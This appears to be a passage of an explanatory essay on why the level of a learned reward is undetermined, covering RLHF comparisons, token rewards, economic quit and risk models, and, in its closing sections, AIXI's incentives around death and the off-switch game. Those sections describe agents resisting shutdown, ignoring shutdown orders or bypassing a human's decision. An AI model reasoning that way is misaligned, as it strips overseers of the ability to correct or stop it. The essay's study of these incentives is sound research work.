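The 2023 study tried the same repair, with extra steps in the absorbing state at a reward of zero. In 30 random grid worlds this moved the highest learned value in each state towards zero, and more comparisons moved it closer, but it didn't reach zero everywhere. An undiscounted agent's choice to end the episode depends on the best loop, meaning the path back to its starting point with the highest total reward. If that total is positive, the agent can circle the loop for ever, and if it is negative, the agent must end the episode. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that treated the learned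 function as a reward with one that took the action with the highest learned value in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total predicted which one would do better. They warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode often remains after the repair.

An agent that takes the highest-valued action avoids the problem, because adding a constant to every action's value doesn't change which is highest. Such an agent also doesn't use the reward level. The maximum optimal advantage is zero in every state, whether the person loves or hates the task.

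### Objections to the regret model

To judge regret, a person must know what the agent should have done. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model assumes people know how actions change states. It proposes a model between sums of reward and regret, which includes the value of what follows but may require less knowledge. Knox and colleagues had made the best route in their delivery game hard to see from most positions, partly to test this assumption, and regret still fitted better than sums of reward. However, the game's grid had only 100 cells, which made the test fairly easy.

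People may also be wrong about the future. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models a person who judges a clip by adding the rewards in it to the rewards he or she believes will follow. It shows that a program can still infer the person's goals, whatever those beliefs are. A program that ignores the beliefs could get the reward level wrong. Someone who is too optimistic about how an unfinished clip will turn out will prefer it to a finished one, and a program that assumes people compare only the total rewards within each clip will attribute the imagined success to the steps in the unfinished clip.

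Regret also doesn't depend on luck, so a person who judges by regret prefers a sensible bet that lost to a foolish bet that won. The delivery game that people played had no randomness, so its data can't show whether people judge decisions or results. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats the version of regret based on results as a separate model.

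Some of the evidence in the 2022 study is less favourable to regret. When the program assumed the wrong model of simulated people, it did worse by assuming regret than by assuming sums. When the researchers tested the rewards learned from real participants on 100 new maps, they found no significant difference between the two models. Learning with regret is also slower, since the program must keep estimating the best policy for each reward it considers.

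One response is to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed participants the calculated regret or sum for each clip, or trained them to follow one of the models, and both methods brought their answers close to the chosen model. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some cases. In a new task, trained participants no longer conformed to one of the models, perhaps because applying it was too tiring. For inferring the reward level, the choice of model matters as much as how well people follow it, because people who judged perfectly by sums would give no information about the level if the clips they compared had equal length.

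### One free constant for every prompt

Chatbot developers collect comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. The usual program treats each response as a single action and learns one reward for it. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the result, and that number can differ from prompt to prompt. This follows from the argument about whole episodes. If people also compared responses across prompts, only one constant, shared by all prompts, would remain undetermined. *IR³*, a method that learns from expert responses, also leaves one constant per prompt undetermined.

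The constants are harmless if the model answers a single prompt, because it can't choose its prompt. But in a conversation, a reply affects what the user writes next and whether the user writes again at all. If a trainer added up the rewards of successive replies, an average reward of +1 would encourage the model to keep the user talking, and an average of −1 would encourage it to end the conversation.

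Developers have commonly avoided this by training each reply as though nothing followed, which amounts to setting γ = 0. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify for conversations and interpret the same programs differently. If people judge by regret, the learned score is an advantage, which already accounts for later turns, and choosing the reply with the highest score is right for any discount factor. The best possible reply to every prompt then scores zero, which removes the free constants by definition, but the scores still don't show which conversations are worth having.

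If people compared each response with an empty one, we could work out the reward level for every prompt, provided we knew what the empty response was worth after each. This exit payoff would have to be known separately for each prompt, because an empty response may be the best reply to a request for help with a crime and a terrible one to a medical emergency.

### Rewards for single tokens

A finer model treats each token as an action, including the end-of-sequence token. Comparisons of complete responses then leave open many ways to spread the reward over the tokens. Suppose we add 0.1 to the reward of every ordinary token, and subtract 0.1 from the end token's reward for each ordinary token before it. A response with 100 ordinary tokens gains 10 from them and loses 10 at the end token. Every response's total stays the same, so comparing complete responses can't show whether an ordinary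 token has a positive or a negative reward. The change is harmless if training uses all the rewards, but if training leaves out the end token's reward, the language model gets an extra 0.1 for every ordinary token it adds.

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) trains language models from demonstrations. In one version, almost every token received a reward of zero or more, whatever it contributed, and the end token received no distinctive reward. The model learned to write longer and longer responses, much as imitation programs with positive rewards prolong their episodes. The uncontrolled growth stopped when the model instead received one reward for the whole response, at the end token.

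Comparisons between responses of different lengths carry some information about the level of token rewards, but it is easy to misread. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first learning a separate reward. It scores each token by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new model and under a fixed reference model, then adds up the scores. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) points out that the gap between two responses' totals then partly reflects their lengths, and uses the average score per token instead. If two responses have 150 and 100 tokens, adding c to every token's score changes the gap between their totals by 50c, so comparisons can in principle determine c. But if people choose longer answers because they are more thorough, training may fit this preference by raising the score of every token. With averages,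 adding c raises both responses' scores by exactly c and leaves the gap unchanged, so averaging removes the length bias but also the only evidence about the level.

The constant also cancels when a program compares single tokens. *TokenRatio* (2026) assumes that at each position the next token of the preferred response is preferred to the next token of the rejected one. Each comparison is between one token and one other, so adding a constant to every token's score does not change the result.

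The theorem on fragments may not apply to comparisons between unfinished text responses of different lengths, because people seem to judge an unfinished response by how they expect it to continue, according to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). If so, their preference for a longer fragment may only mean that it looks closer to a good ending, and we can't treat that preference as the reward for the extra tokens.

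Engineers can also set the level on purpose. *Length Value Model* (2026) attaches a length reward to each token and trains a program to predict the future total. The language model then gets an immediate signal at each token about whether continuing is worthwhile, whereas the signal from a length penalty at the end of the response has to be passed back through the whole text. The engineers choose this level according to how much they care about brevity, rather than inferring it from comparisons.

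Responses can grow longer for reasons other than token rewards that are too high. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a small reasoning model trained with PPO, a common training algorithm. It shows that under common settings, a negative reward for the final answer favours longer responses and a positive one favours shorter responses. This happens because PPO averages its training loss over the tokens of a response, so a longer wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token. A constant reward per token would have the opposite effect, favouring shorter responses when negative and longer ones when positive.

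## What do human quitting and risk-taking reveal about the value of continuing?

Economists have estimated what continuing is worth from people's decisions to end shifts, resign from jobs and accept money to do dangerous work. Each estimate depends on what the person gets by leaving. A taxi driver who ends a shift gets an evening at home, which is similar from day to day. Someone who resigns may get anything from a better job to long unemployment. In studies of dangerous work, researchers have to choose the value of death themselves.

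### When a taxi driver goes home

After every drop-off, a New York taxi driver can look for another passenger or stop for the day. In *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025) estimated a model of this choice from the city's records of 27.8 million trips in the summer of 2012. As in other dynamic discrete choice models, the drivers look ahead and receive hidden shocks, but here payoffs are measured in dollars. A driver who stops keeps the day's fares minus a cost for the hours worked, while one who continues gets a new fare, uses up more time and moves to a new place. Buchholz and colleagues took the probabilities of these outcomes from the records.

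The model assigns no separate value to what the driver does after the shift, so the estimated cost of time combines how unpleasant driving is with how much the driver would enjoy being elsewhere. For owner-operators on weekday day shifts, the last hour before quitting had an estimated time cost of $40.73 and brought in $36.94. If an hour at home is worth $50.73 to such a driver, an hour of driving is worth +$10, excluding fares. If an hour at home is worth only $10.73, an hour of driving is worth −$30. Both cases fit the same estimate, so even 27.8 million trips can't separate the step reward from the exit payoff.

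At 3.8 trips an hour, these owner-operators lost about a dollar on each trip near the end of a shift, though one might expect them to stop before an hour cost more than it earned. Buchholz and colleagues attribute the gap to the shocks. In the one-state task, too, a demonstrator could accept a slightly negative reward because staying kept its options open. But the standard error of the $40.73 is almost $19, so there may be no gap to explain. Across the study's eight groups of drivers, the last hour cost between about $41 and $59 and earned between about $37 and $41.

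Buchholz and colleagues also added a small penalty on large shocks. Without it, the fitting program fit mainly the many decisions to continue and explained the few decisions to quit by making the shocks enormous. The inferred level depends on how erratic the demonstrator is, so the penalty may also have affected the estimated cost of time.

Some drivers did not freely choose when to quit. Those who leased a cab for the day shift had to return it by 4 or 5 p.m. Their estimated cost of time rises more steeply during the shift than any other group's, and Buchholz and colleagues suspect that the deadline is the reason. If so, some of what the model estimates as a dislike of long hours is an effect of the deadline.

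### Do drivers stop at a target?

The inference also fails if drivers follow a rule that has little to do with the value of the next hour. In 1997 Colin Camerer and colleagues found that New York drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour, as though they had decided to go home after making, say, $200. A driver with such a target quits early on a good day, when another hour would pay well, and an observer would conclude that the hour was worth less than going home. On a bad day the driver keeps working for lower pay, and the observer would conclude that another hour was worth more than going home.

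Buchholz and colleagues reproduced this pattern and then showed that breaks could explain it. With a method like Camerer's, a 10% higher wage was associated with roughly 7% fewer hours. But drivers spend more time on breaks late in a shift, which lowers the average hourly earnings of long shifts whatever the driver's motives. When they replaced the actual waiting times between trips with expected ones, a 10% higher wage was associated with about 4% more hours. They also used their own model to simulate drivers who have no targets, and these drivers appeared to have targets when analysed with the older method.

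Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, argue that a driver's earnings target adjusts during the day, with a lag. They found that after 8.5 hours of work, a driver who has earned 10% more is 3% more likely to stop, or 10% more likely if the extra money came in the most recent hour. Buchholz and colleagues reply that a lucrative late trip often ends far from Manhattan, where the next passenger is hard to find. In their analysis, high earnings in the eighth hour make drivers more likely to stop only if the money came from trips to places with poor prospects.

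Researchers still disagree about whether drivers work toward income targets. Farber, who also modelled the decision to stop or continue after each trip, found little evidence that they do. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* finds evidence of targets in Singapore, using income that drivers lost by chance when passengers cancelled or failed to appear. Those losses are less related to where a trip ends, so the explanation from New York may not apply there.

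### Resigning from a job

Resigning affects more of a person's life than ending a shift does, but its exit payoff is harder to measure. A driver who stops at five o'clock faces much the same choice the next day, whereas a worker who resigns may have a better offer, a sick parent or no plan at all, and employment records seldom show which.

The payoff from quitting can also change without the observer noticing. Suppose most workers resign only once they have another offer. Fewer offers arrive in a recession, so fewer people resign. An observer who treated K as fixed would wrongly infer that their jobs had become more pleasant.

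### Accepting a risk of death for money

People can show what continuing is worth to them without leaving for good. Almost everyone accepts small risks of dying, and some accept them for money, for instance by taking a dangerous job that pays more than a safe one. If 10,000 workers each accept $800 for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they receive $8 million in total, and on average one of them dies from the added risk. Economists call the $8 million the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people accept for small risks, so it doesn't imply that anyone would accept certain death for $8 million.

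Health economists use this price to fix the constant in the utility of being alive. Like any constant shift, it matters only when a person can affect how long life lasts, so models of saving and spending can ignore it. Let V be the utility of the person's remaining life, K the utility of dying, and m the utility of one more dollar. Someone who is only just willing to accept w dollars for a small extra risk δ of dying now must gain as much as they lose:

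mw = δ(V − K), and so w/δ = (V − K)/m.

The ratio w/δ is the value of a statistical life. By convention, economists set K to zero, so the utility of a year alive is its utility relative to being dead.

As an illustration, take a worker who expects to live another 40 years, spends $40,000 in each, and does not discount the future. Dividing $8 million by 40 gives $200,000 per year, or five times what the worker spends. To find the constant itself, we need to know how utility u depends on spending c. If u = b + log c, one more dollar adds 1/40,000. A year then has a utility of 200,000/40,000 = 5, and

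b = 5 − log 40,000 ≈ −5.6.

The shape of this curve affects the value of a poorer life, but not the value of a year at the worker's present spending. With the logarithm, utility reaches zero when spending falls to about $270 a year. If instead u = b − a/c for some positive number a, the value of an extra dollar falls faster as spending rises, and the same $8 million implies that utility reaches zero at about $6,700. So the price that these workers accept for risk can determine the level of utility for people like them, but it doesn't reliably show whether much poorer people find life worth living.

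In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) argue that health takes a growing share of budgets because the marginal utility of consumption falls quickly as people get richer. A third car adds little, but extra years of life do not lose value in the same way, so people spend more of their income on getting them. Hall and Jones cite Sherwin Rosen's 1988 article on the value of changes in life expectancy. In later work on economic growth and safety, Jones finds that the best balance between the two depends crucially on the shape of the utility function. For many conventional utility functions, including the logarithm, safety eventually takes priority over growth, and in some cases the best growth rate falls to zero.

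Setting K to zero also leaves out the fear of dying, which is separate from the loss of the remaining years. Suppose this fear matters as much to the worker as losing $2 million. Then the remaining years account for only $6 million of the $8 million, and each is worth $150,000 rather than $200,000. Wanting to stay alive for the sake of small children would likewise raise the pay the worker demands for taking risks. The estimated value of the remaining years would be negative only if such motives were worth more than $8 million, so in this example the sign of the estimate is more reliable than its size.

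People may also misjudge the risk. Many give small probabilities too much weight. If the workers treat a risk of 1 in 10,000 as 2 in 10,000, the correct figure is $4 million and a year is worth $100,000. A worker who doesn't know the job is dangerous makes the opposite error and accepts the risk for no extra pay.

### Asking people to compare lives with death

Researchers can state the risks outright in a survey. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) described five lives to 300 people in the United Kingdom. The person with the best life loves their job, family and sport, while the person with the worst cannot work and always feels lonely. Participants then chose between having one life for certain and taking a gamble with known chances of a better or a worse one, or in some cases death.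 Most were risk-averse.

Suppose someone is indifferent between a middling life for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best life and a 10% chance of death. If death has a utility of 0 and the best life has a utility of 1, the middling life has a utility of 0.9. A life can also have a utility below 0 on this scale. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people rated some states of health and wellbeing as worse than being dead.

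In a pilot study for *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023) asked 128 people to rate two points on a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10. On average, participants placed indifference between being alive and being dead at 1.3, and "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" at 5.3. By these averages, someone at 3 would be dissatisfied with life but still prefer to go on living. In earlier surveys, each with fewer than 100 people, the point of indifference was also low, at roughly 0.6, 2 and 2.5 out of 10, although the last used a different scale.

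The choice of zero point can reverse a policy decision. In an example from Samuelsson and colleagues, one programme raises 100 people from 6 to 8 for a year, which gains 200 points. Another gives 100 people an extra year at 6. Those extra years are worth 600 points if the zero point is 0, 470 if it is 1.3, the pilot's figure, and only 100 if it is 5. It is not clear that a policymaker should use the pilot's figure, since participants who preferred life at 2 may have been thinking of their families, of dying itself or of the chance that things would improve.

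### The economic theory of suicide

Hamermesh and Soss (1974) extended the economics of choice over time to suicide in *An Economic Theory of Suicide*. In *Suicide, Age, and Wellbeing*, Case and Deaton (2015) summarise the theory as saying that people end their lives when the utility of being dead is higher than that of staying alive. This is the stay-or-quit rule with death as the exit. If the theory were right, we would expect higher suicide rates in groups whose members are doing worse.

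Case and Deaton compared suicide rates with large surveys of wellbeing and found that the two mostly do not match. American men die by suicide almost four times as often as women, yet they rate their lives only slightly lower and report less stress, worry and pain. From 2010 to 2013, suicide rates and people's ratings of their lives both rose. Differences between days of the week do not match either, and they think these weekly patterns favour other theories over the economic one. On the economic theory, suicide depends on a judgement about decades of future life, which should hardly change from one day to the next. Physical pain, by contrast, strongly predicted suicide in many contexts.

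Smith (2019), in *It is Time to Kill the Economic Theory of Suicide*, calls the model "fundamentally flawed" and rejects its prediction that rates rise with age. In Case and Deaton's figures for 2013 they rose with age among men but were highest in middle age among women. (Case and Deaton note that the prediction does not strictly follow from the model.)

Evidence from individuals counts more strongly against the theory. Suicidal crises are often brief, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. A settled preference for death would not pass so quickly. A suicide or an attempt is evidence of a crisis, often one involving depression or severe pain, and an observer should not treat it as the person's considered judgement of what the rest of their life was worth.

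### Which hours would people skip?

Researchers can look for the zero point without mentioning death. The psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene contacted people at random moments, asked what they were doing, and asked whether they would jump forward to the end of the activity if doing so had no bad consequences. Someone who skipped making tea would still make it, but the next thing they experienced would be drinking it. The study is unpublished, but Fast Company Middle East's *The surprising benefit of learning to resist the urge to skip* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's account of it.

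Asking people whether they would skip an hour suits an observer who wants to know the reward level. Skipping replaces the hour with no experience and leaves everything afterwards unchanged, so the exit payoff is zero and the answer doesn't depend on fear of dying or the prospect of another job. The question also specifies what "nothing" means, which people had to guess when they compared a clip of behaviour with an empty clip.

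The 8,500 participants would have skipped 40% of their lives. Their bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of their good ones, and for more than a tenth of participants the bad outweighed the good. Whether someone would skip an hour shows only whether its value is below or above zero, so the 60% figure must also depend on some measure of intensity. If both figures describe the same hours, the average hour people would skip was about nine-tenths as bad as the average hour they would keep was good.

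Taxi drivers might gladly skip most of a shift if they still earned the fares, but they would not go home early, because they would lose the fares. Their decision to keep driving depends on both the fares and the experience of driving. Asking whether they would skip the time but keep the fares separates the two.

Asking people whether they would skip an experience has weaknesses of its own. Someone on the way to a party may want to skip a pleasant journey because they are eager to arrive, and someone sitting with a dying friend may refuse to skip an hour that feels terrible. The participants were also richer and better educated than average, and they only imagined the choice. The result for the unhappiest tenth does not show that these people would be better off dead. They may care about their children or their work, and the question is deliberately framed so that skipping time would not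 undo anything they achieve in it.

### Why people stay

Inertia is one of several human habits that make staying look better than it is. Suppose a worker leaves at 1% of steps, with K = 0, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. If she reconsiders her job at every step, the one-state formula gives a reward of +0.45 per step. If she thinks about leaving at only one step in fifty, and then leaves half the time, her quit rate is still 1% but her reward is about −0.01 per step. These rewards are calculations from the model, not published results. People can go years without considering whether to change jobs, but taxi drivers face the decision to stop or continue about twenty times in an average shift, so inattention is a less likely explanation for their choices.

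Sunk costs have a similar effect. A doctor who dislikes medicine may stay because leaving would seem to waste ten years of training, even though she can't get those years back either way. If wasting them feels like a loss of 5 when she leaves, she acts as though K were −5. An observer who sets K to 0 and sees a quit rate of 1% will conclude that she enjoys the work, when she actually dislikes it slightly.

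Some people want to leave and can't. Prisoners, for example, have a quit rate of zero, and an observer who applied the formula to that rate would infer an infinite reward. More often, people can leave but would lose something by doing so, such as a visa or health insurance that depends on their job. An observer who overlooks that loss will mistake the wish to avoid it for enjoyment of the work.

A job can also look worse than it is if the employer's records count dismissals as resignations, or if people quit in anger and later regret it. For long commitments, the bigger problem is probably that people stay for reasons other than liking the job, because inertia, sunk costs and expensive exits can all affect the same person at once. A low quit rate is then weak evidence that people like where they are, but a high quit rate among people who had to pay to leave is better evidence that they did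 not like it.

Staying out of duty is different, because it need not be a mistake. A father who keeps a dull job to support his family may have weighed everything correctly. An observer can then infer that staying is better than leaving by the father's own standards, which include his family's welfare, but not that the job is good for him.

### Choice and wellbeing

Kahneman and colleagues distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a decision, from experienced utility, how good or bad it feels. The two differ in the father's case. Quitting and risk-taking are evidence of decision utility, which can differ from experienced utility because of duty or because people remember badly. Kahneman and colleagues describe systematic errors in how people evaluate past episodes, which can lead them to prefer a plainly worse option. If someone leaves a job because of a distorted memory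 of it, a stopping model will treat that choice like any other.

Everyday life has many examples of the gap. *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities* (2016), which tracked the activities and moods of over 28,000 people through a phone app, starts from the fact that people routinely do unpleasant but necessary things. *Just how miserable is work?* cites a finding that parents say spending time with their children is very enjoyable in general but rate specific episodes of it among their least pleasant activities. It treats neither answer as better, because the right measure depends on the question. A parent who would never give up those hours may value them in a way that momentary feelings don't capture.

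Krekel and a co-author used people's momentary feelings to estimate the value of time, at £12.20 for an hour of waiting and £8.40 for an hour of commuting. These figures are similar to estimates based on what people choose to pay to save time. This agreement is encouraging for anyone who infers wellbeing from choices, but the price of an hour saved depends on how waiting compares with some other use of the hour, so it would not change if every hour of the day felt better by the same amount.

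## What could a system that learns human values get wrong, and what would help?

A system usually infers someone's reward so that it can act for them, for example by planning their work or advising them on jobs. Whether a wrong reward level does harm depends on the decisions the system makes. In the earlier example, a person leaves at 1% of steps, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. This behaviour fits both an exit payoff K of 0, with a reward of +0.45 per step and V = 4.61, and a K of −5, with a reward of −0.05 per step and V = −0.39.

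### Decisions that depend on the level

The table shows how much the person gains or loses from five decisions. (These are calculations from the model and not published results.)

| Decision | If K = 0 | If K = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| End the episode through the person's own exit | −4.61 | −4.61 |
| Lock that exit | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Add 0.1 to the reward of every step | +0.94 | +0.94 |
| End the episode through a new exit worth 0 | −4.61 | +0.39 |
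| Start such an episode for someone who would otherwise get 0 | +4.61 | −0.39 |

Ending the episode through the person's own exit replaces V with K, and V − K is 4.61 in both cases because r − (1−γ)K is the same. A system can therefore decide when this person should leave without knowing the level, but it would need the level to decide whether to move the person to a different exit, because it would have to compare V with something other than K.

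Starting a new episode is risky for the same reason, but only if never starting has a different outcome from quitting. If people who never take a job end up in the same position as those who resign, taking the job is worth 4.61 in both cases. But suppose that resigning carries a penalty of 5, which people who never took the job escape. A system that overlooks the penalty will attribute the low quit rate to enjoyment and sign people up for work that leaves each of them 0.39 worse off. That loss is small, but a system that assigns a value of 4.61 to every new episode has a reason to start as many as it can.

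Under the general test in Gao's *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026), the data can settle a question only if its answer is the same for all values of the unknowns that the model treats as equivalent. Levels of welfare usually fail this test, and so do percentage changes. Gao compares them to temperatures. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvin. Similarly, adding 0.1 to the reward at each step raises it by 22% if K = 0, but if K = −5 it takes the reward from −0.05 to +0.05, which no percentage describes sensibly.

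Forecasts of welfare can be very wrong, as in the example of the firm that can leave its market. Kalouptsidi and colleagues calculated how much a 10% subsidy on entry costs would change the value of a firm outside the market when demand is high. The true change is a rise of 5.4. The model with the scrap value set to zero predicts a fall of 0.3, and the model with the fixed cost set to zero predicts a rise of 88.

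A prediction about a new option is safe only if the option's payoff is a weighted average of existing options' payoffs, plus a known amount if necessary, and the option leads to the same weighted mixture of their next states. A second exit meets these conditions if its payoff is 1 more than the present exit's, but not if its payoff is exactly 0.

Applying one person's rewards to another is also unsafe if only some of the payoffs carry over. Suppose the system must predict whether Ann would stay in Bob's job, which he leaves at 1% of steps. She would get the same reward per step as Bob, but her exit is worth 0. She will also leave at 1% of steps if Bob's exit is worth 0, but at about 19% if his is worth −5.

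Decisions that are safe for a single person may stop being safe when several people affect one another. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that the data determine the effect of a known addition to payoffs for a single agent, but not when agents compete. For example, a pay rise for every driver in a city changes how many others are on the road, and that response can depend on the levels of their payoffs.

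### The system's own exit

A system that learns values can also have its episode ended, because people can turn it off. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine how an agent's reward level affects whether it avoids termination. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of very general intelligence.

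Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.03 as the probability that the agent dies at that step, after which it neither observes nor acts. The formula for expected reward leaves out the missing part. They prove that this is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with a reward of 0, although the designer never specified that reward.

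Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can get 0.6 per step by carrying on. Death gives 0, so it carries on. Now subtract 1 from every reward. Carrying on gives −0.4 per step and death still gives 0, so the agent does better by dying. Martin and colleagues prove that if no reward is negative and some action has a positive value, an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, such an agent takes an action of that kind whenever one is available.

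Experience may not correct the agent's view of death, because the agent never observes anything after dying. AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk. On the path it follows, its estimate of the probability of death eventually falls to zero, whatever the true risk.

A designer can remove the dependence on the reward level by adding the death state explicitly and shifting its reward along with the others. Martin and colleagues also suggest exploiting the dependence by giving an agent negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it became competent enough, with no explicit rule to circumvent. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) revisits the theory and studies other ways to value the missing probability.

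These theorems take the reward as given, but a system that learns its reward from people could have the same problem. If a convention in the fitting program makes most of the learned rewards positive, and shutdown counts as 0, the system has an incentive to avoid shutdown, and this incentive does not come from anyone's values.

### The off-switch game

A person who turns a system off may know that its reward is wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that takes this possibility into account. The robot's objective is to maximise a human's utility, but it is uncertain what that utility is. It is considering an action worth U to her, and she knows U. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it act or switch it off, which also gives 0.

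Suppose the action is to start another episode for the person who quits at 1% of steps, and the robot considers K = 0 and K = −5 equally likely. Acting at once has an expected value of about 2.1, the average of 4.61 and −0.39. If the robot waits, a rational human lets it go ahead when U is 4.61 and presses the switch when U is −0.39. Waiting has an expected value of half of 4.61, or about 2.3, so the robot gains about 0.2 by leaving the decision to her.

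Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The robot can infer the sign of U from whether she switches it off, much as an observer can infer from a decision to stay or quit whether continuing beats the exit. Her choice therefore gives evidence about the level, but only relative to the robot being off.

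The robot's incentive to wait weakens if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she lets the robot act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β makes her choices more random. With β = 1, she allows the good action 99% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time, and waiting is still worth about 2.2. With β = 2, she allows them 91% and 45% of the time, and waiting is worth only 2.0, so the robot does better to bypass her.

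If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot act, π′ is its slope, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she pressed the switch at random. A robot with no uncertainty (σ = 0) waits only if it expects her never to overrule it. Not deferring to the human is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

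*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other beliefs and other kinds of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) again finds that, when the human's rationality is limited, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that more uncertainty than the evidence warrants makes the robot less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible.

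### When the robot would not wait

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the argument fails if the robot's model of the human's utility contains an error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. With 10% probability, a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she tells it, and it ignores an order to shut down because it expects to do better by continuing. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases, which is an average loss of 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the robot.

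A convention about the exit payoff can cause a similar failure. If the programmers have fixed K at 0, the robot assigns zero probability to K = −5 and is certain that another episode is worth 4.61. When the human presses the switch, the robot can only conclude that she has made a mistake.

Carey shows that programmers can restore a positive expected value, of 0.9, by hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown order. But a faulty robot may find a way to avoid any situation in which people can give the order. Programmers could try to prevent this by raising the robot's reward for shutting down, but if the reward is large, a robot that works properly shuts down too, and is useless. If the reward equals what the robot would have received by continuing, the robot still avoids the order whenever avoiding it brings even a slight gain.

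*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that the robot can also resist correction after small changes to three other assumptions of the original game: it is played only once, the human is rational, and giving feedback has no downside for her. A reader's comment on that work raises another problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned everything it can, it may have no uncertainty left and so no reason to defer.

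The human may also lack information that the robot has. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code gives 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, modern code gives −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0, and not running the code gives 0. If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75. The assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human for her own benefit. Garber and colleagues also find cases in which giving the human more information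 makes the assistant defer less.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI agent might not value learning, or might be unsure that it would learn people's actual preferences. The second concern also applies to learning the level of the reward function, because someone who presses the off switch out of fear or habit reveals little about whether the action was good.

### Remedies and their costs

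The case for this danger rests on proofs and calculated examples. None of these works includes an experiment in which a system learned from people's quitting and then made a harmful decision about a new exit or episode, and none tests whether a wrong level in a learned reward makes a system resist shutdown. The closest evidence comes from the simulated imitation programs that prolonged their episodes or cut them short. We can therefore compare the remedies by their assumptions and drawbacks, but not by how well they work in practice.

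A system can keep a probability distribution over K instead of a single value. In the example, a new episode is worth K + 4.61, so the system only needs to know whether K is above −4.61 to decide whether to start one. Watching the person for longer doesn't change the distribution the designers chose. If 0 and −5 are the only possibilities, a system that maximises expected value starts the episode unless it gives −5 a probability above 92%. The designers' initial guess can therefore determine whether the system starts the episode. One advantage is that watching never removes this uncertainty, so a robot that learns only from such behaviour keeps some reason to defer to a person who knows K.

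Designers who don't trust their initial guess can calculate bounds instead. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, a later version of their work on bounds, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) consider a 20% subsidy on a firm's entry cost. If they assume only that staying out is worth 0, that costs are not negative, and that variable profits are known, the subsidy raises the firm's average value by between 0 and 1.82. The true figure is 0.95. If they also assume that profits rise with demand, and that entry costs more than the first period's profit but less than the expected profit from staying for ever, the range narrows to between 0.45 and 1.82. The effect must therefore be positive, even though they haven't fixed the scrap value. These assumptions also rule out the usual convention of setting the scrap value to zero.

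Bounds can also leave a decision open. Kalouptsidi and colleagues reanalysed a study of exporting firms, which had found that subsidies on export revenue gave the best return and subsidies on entry costs the worst. The ranking held under weaker assumptions about costs only if scrap values were the same in every state. Without that condition, subsidies on entry costs might give the best return.

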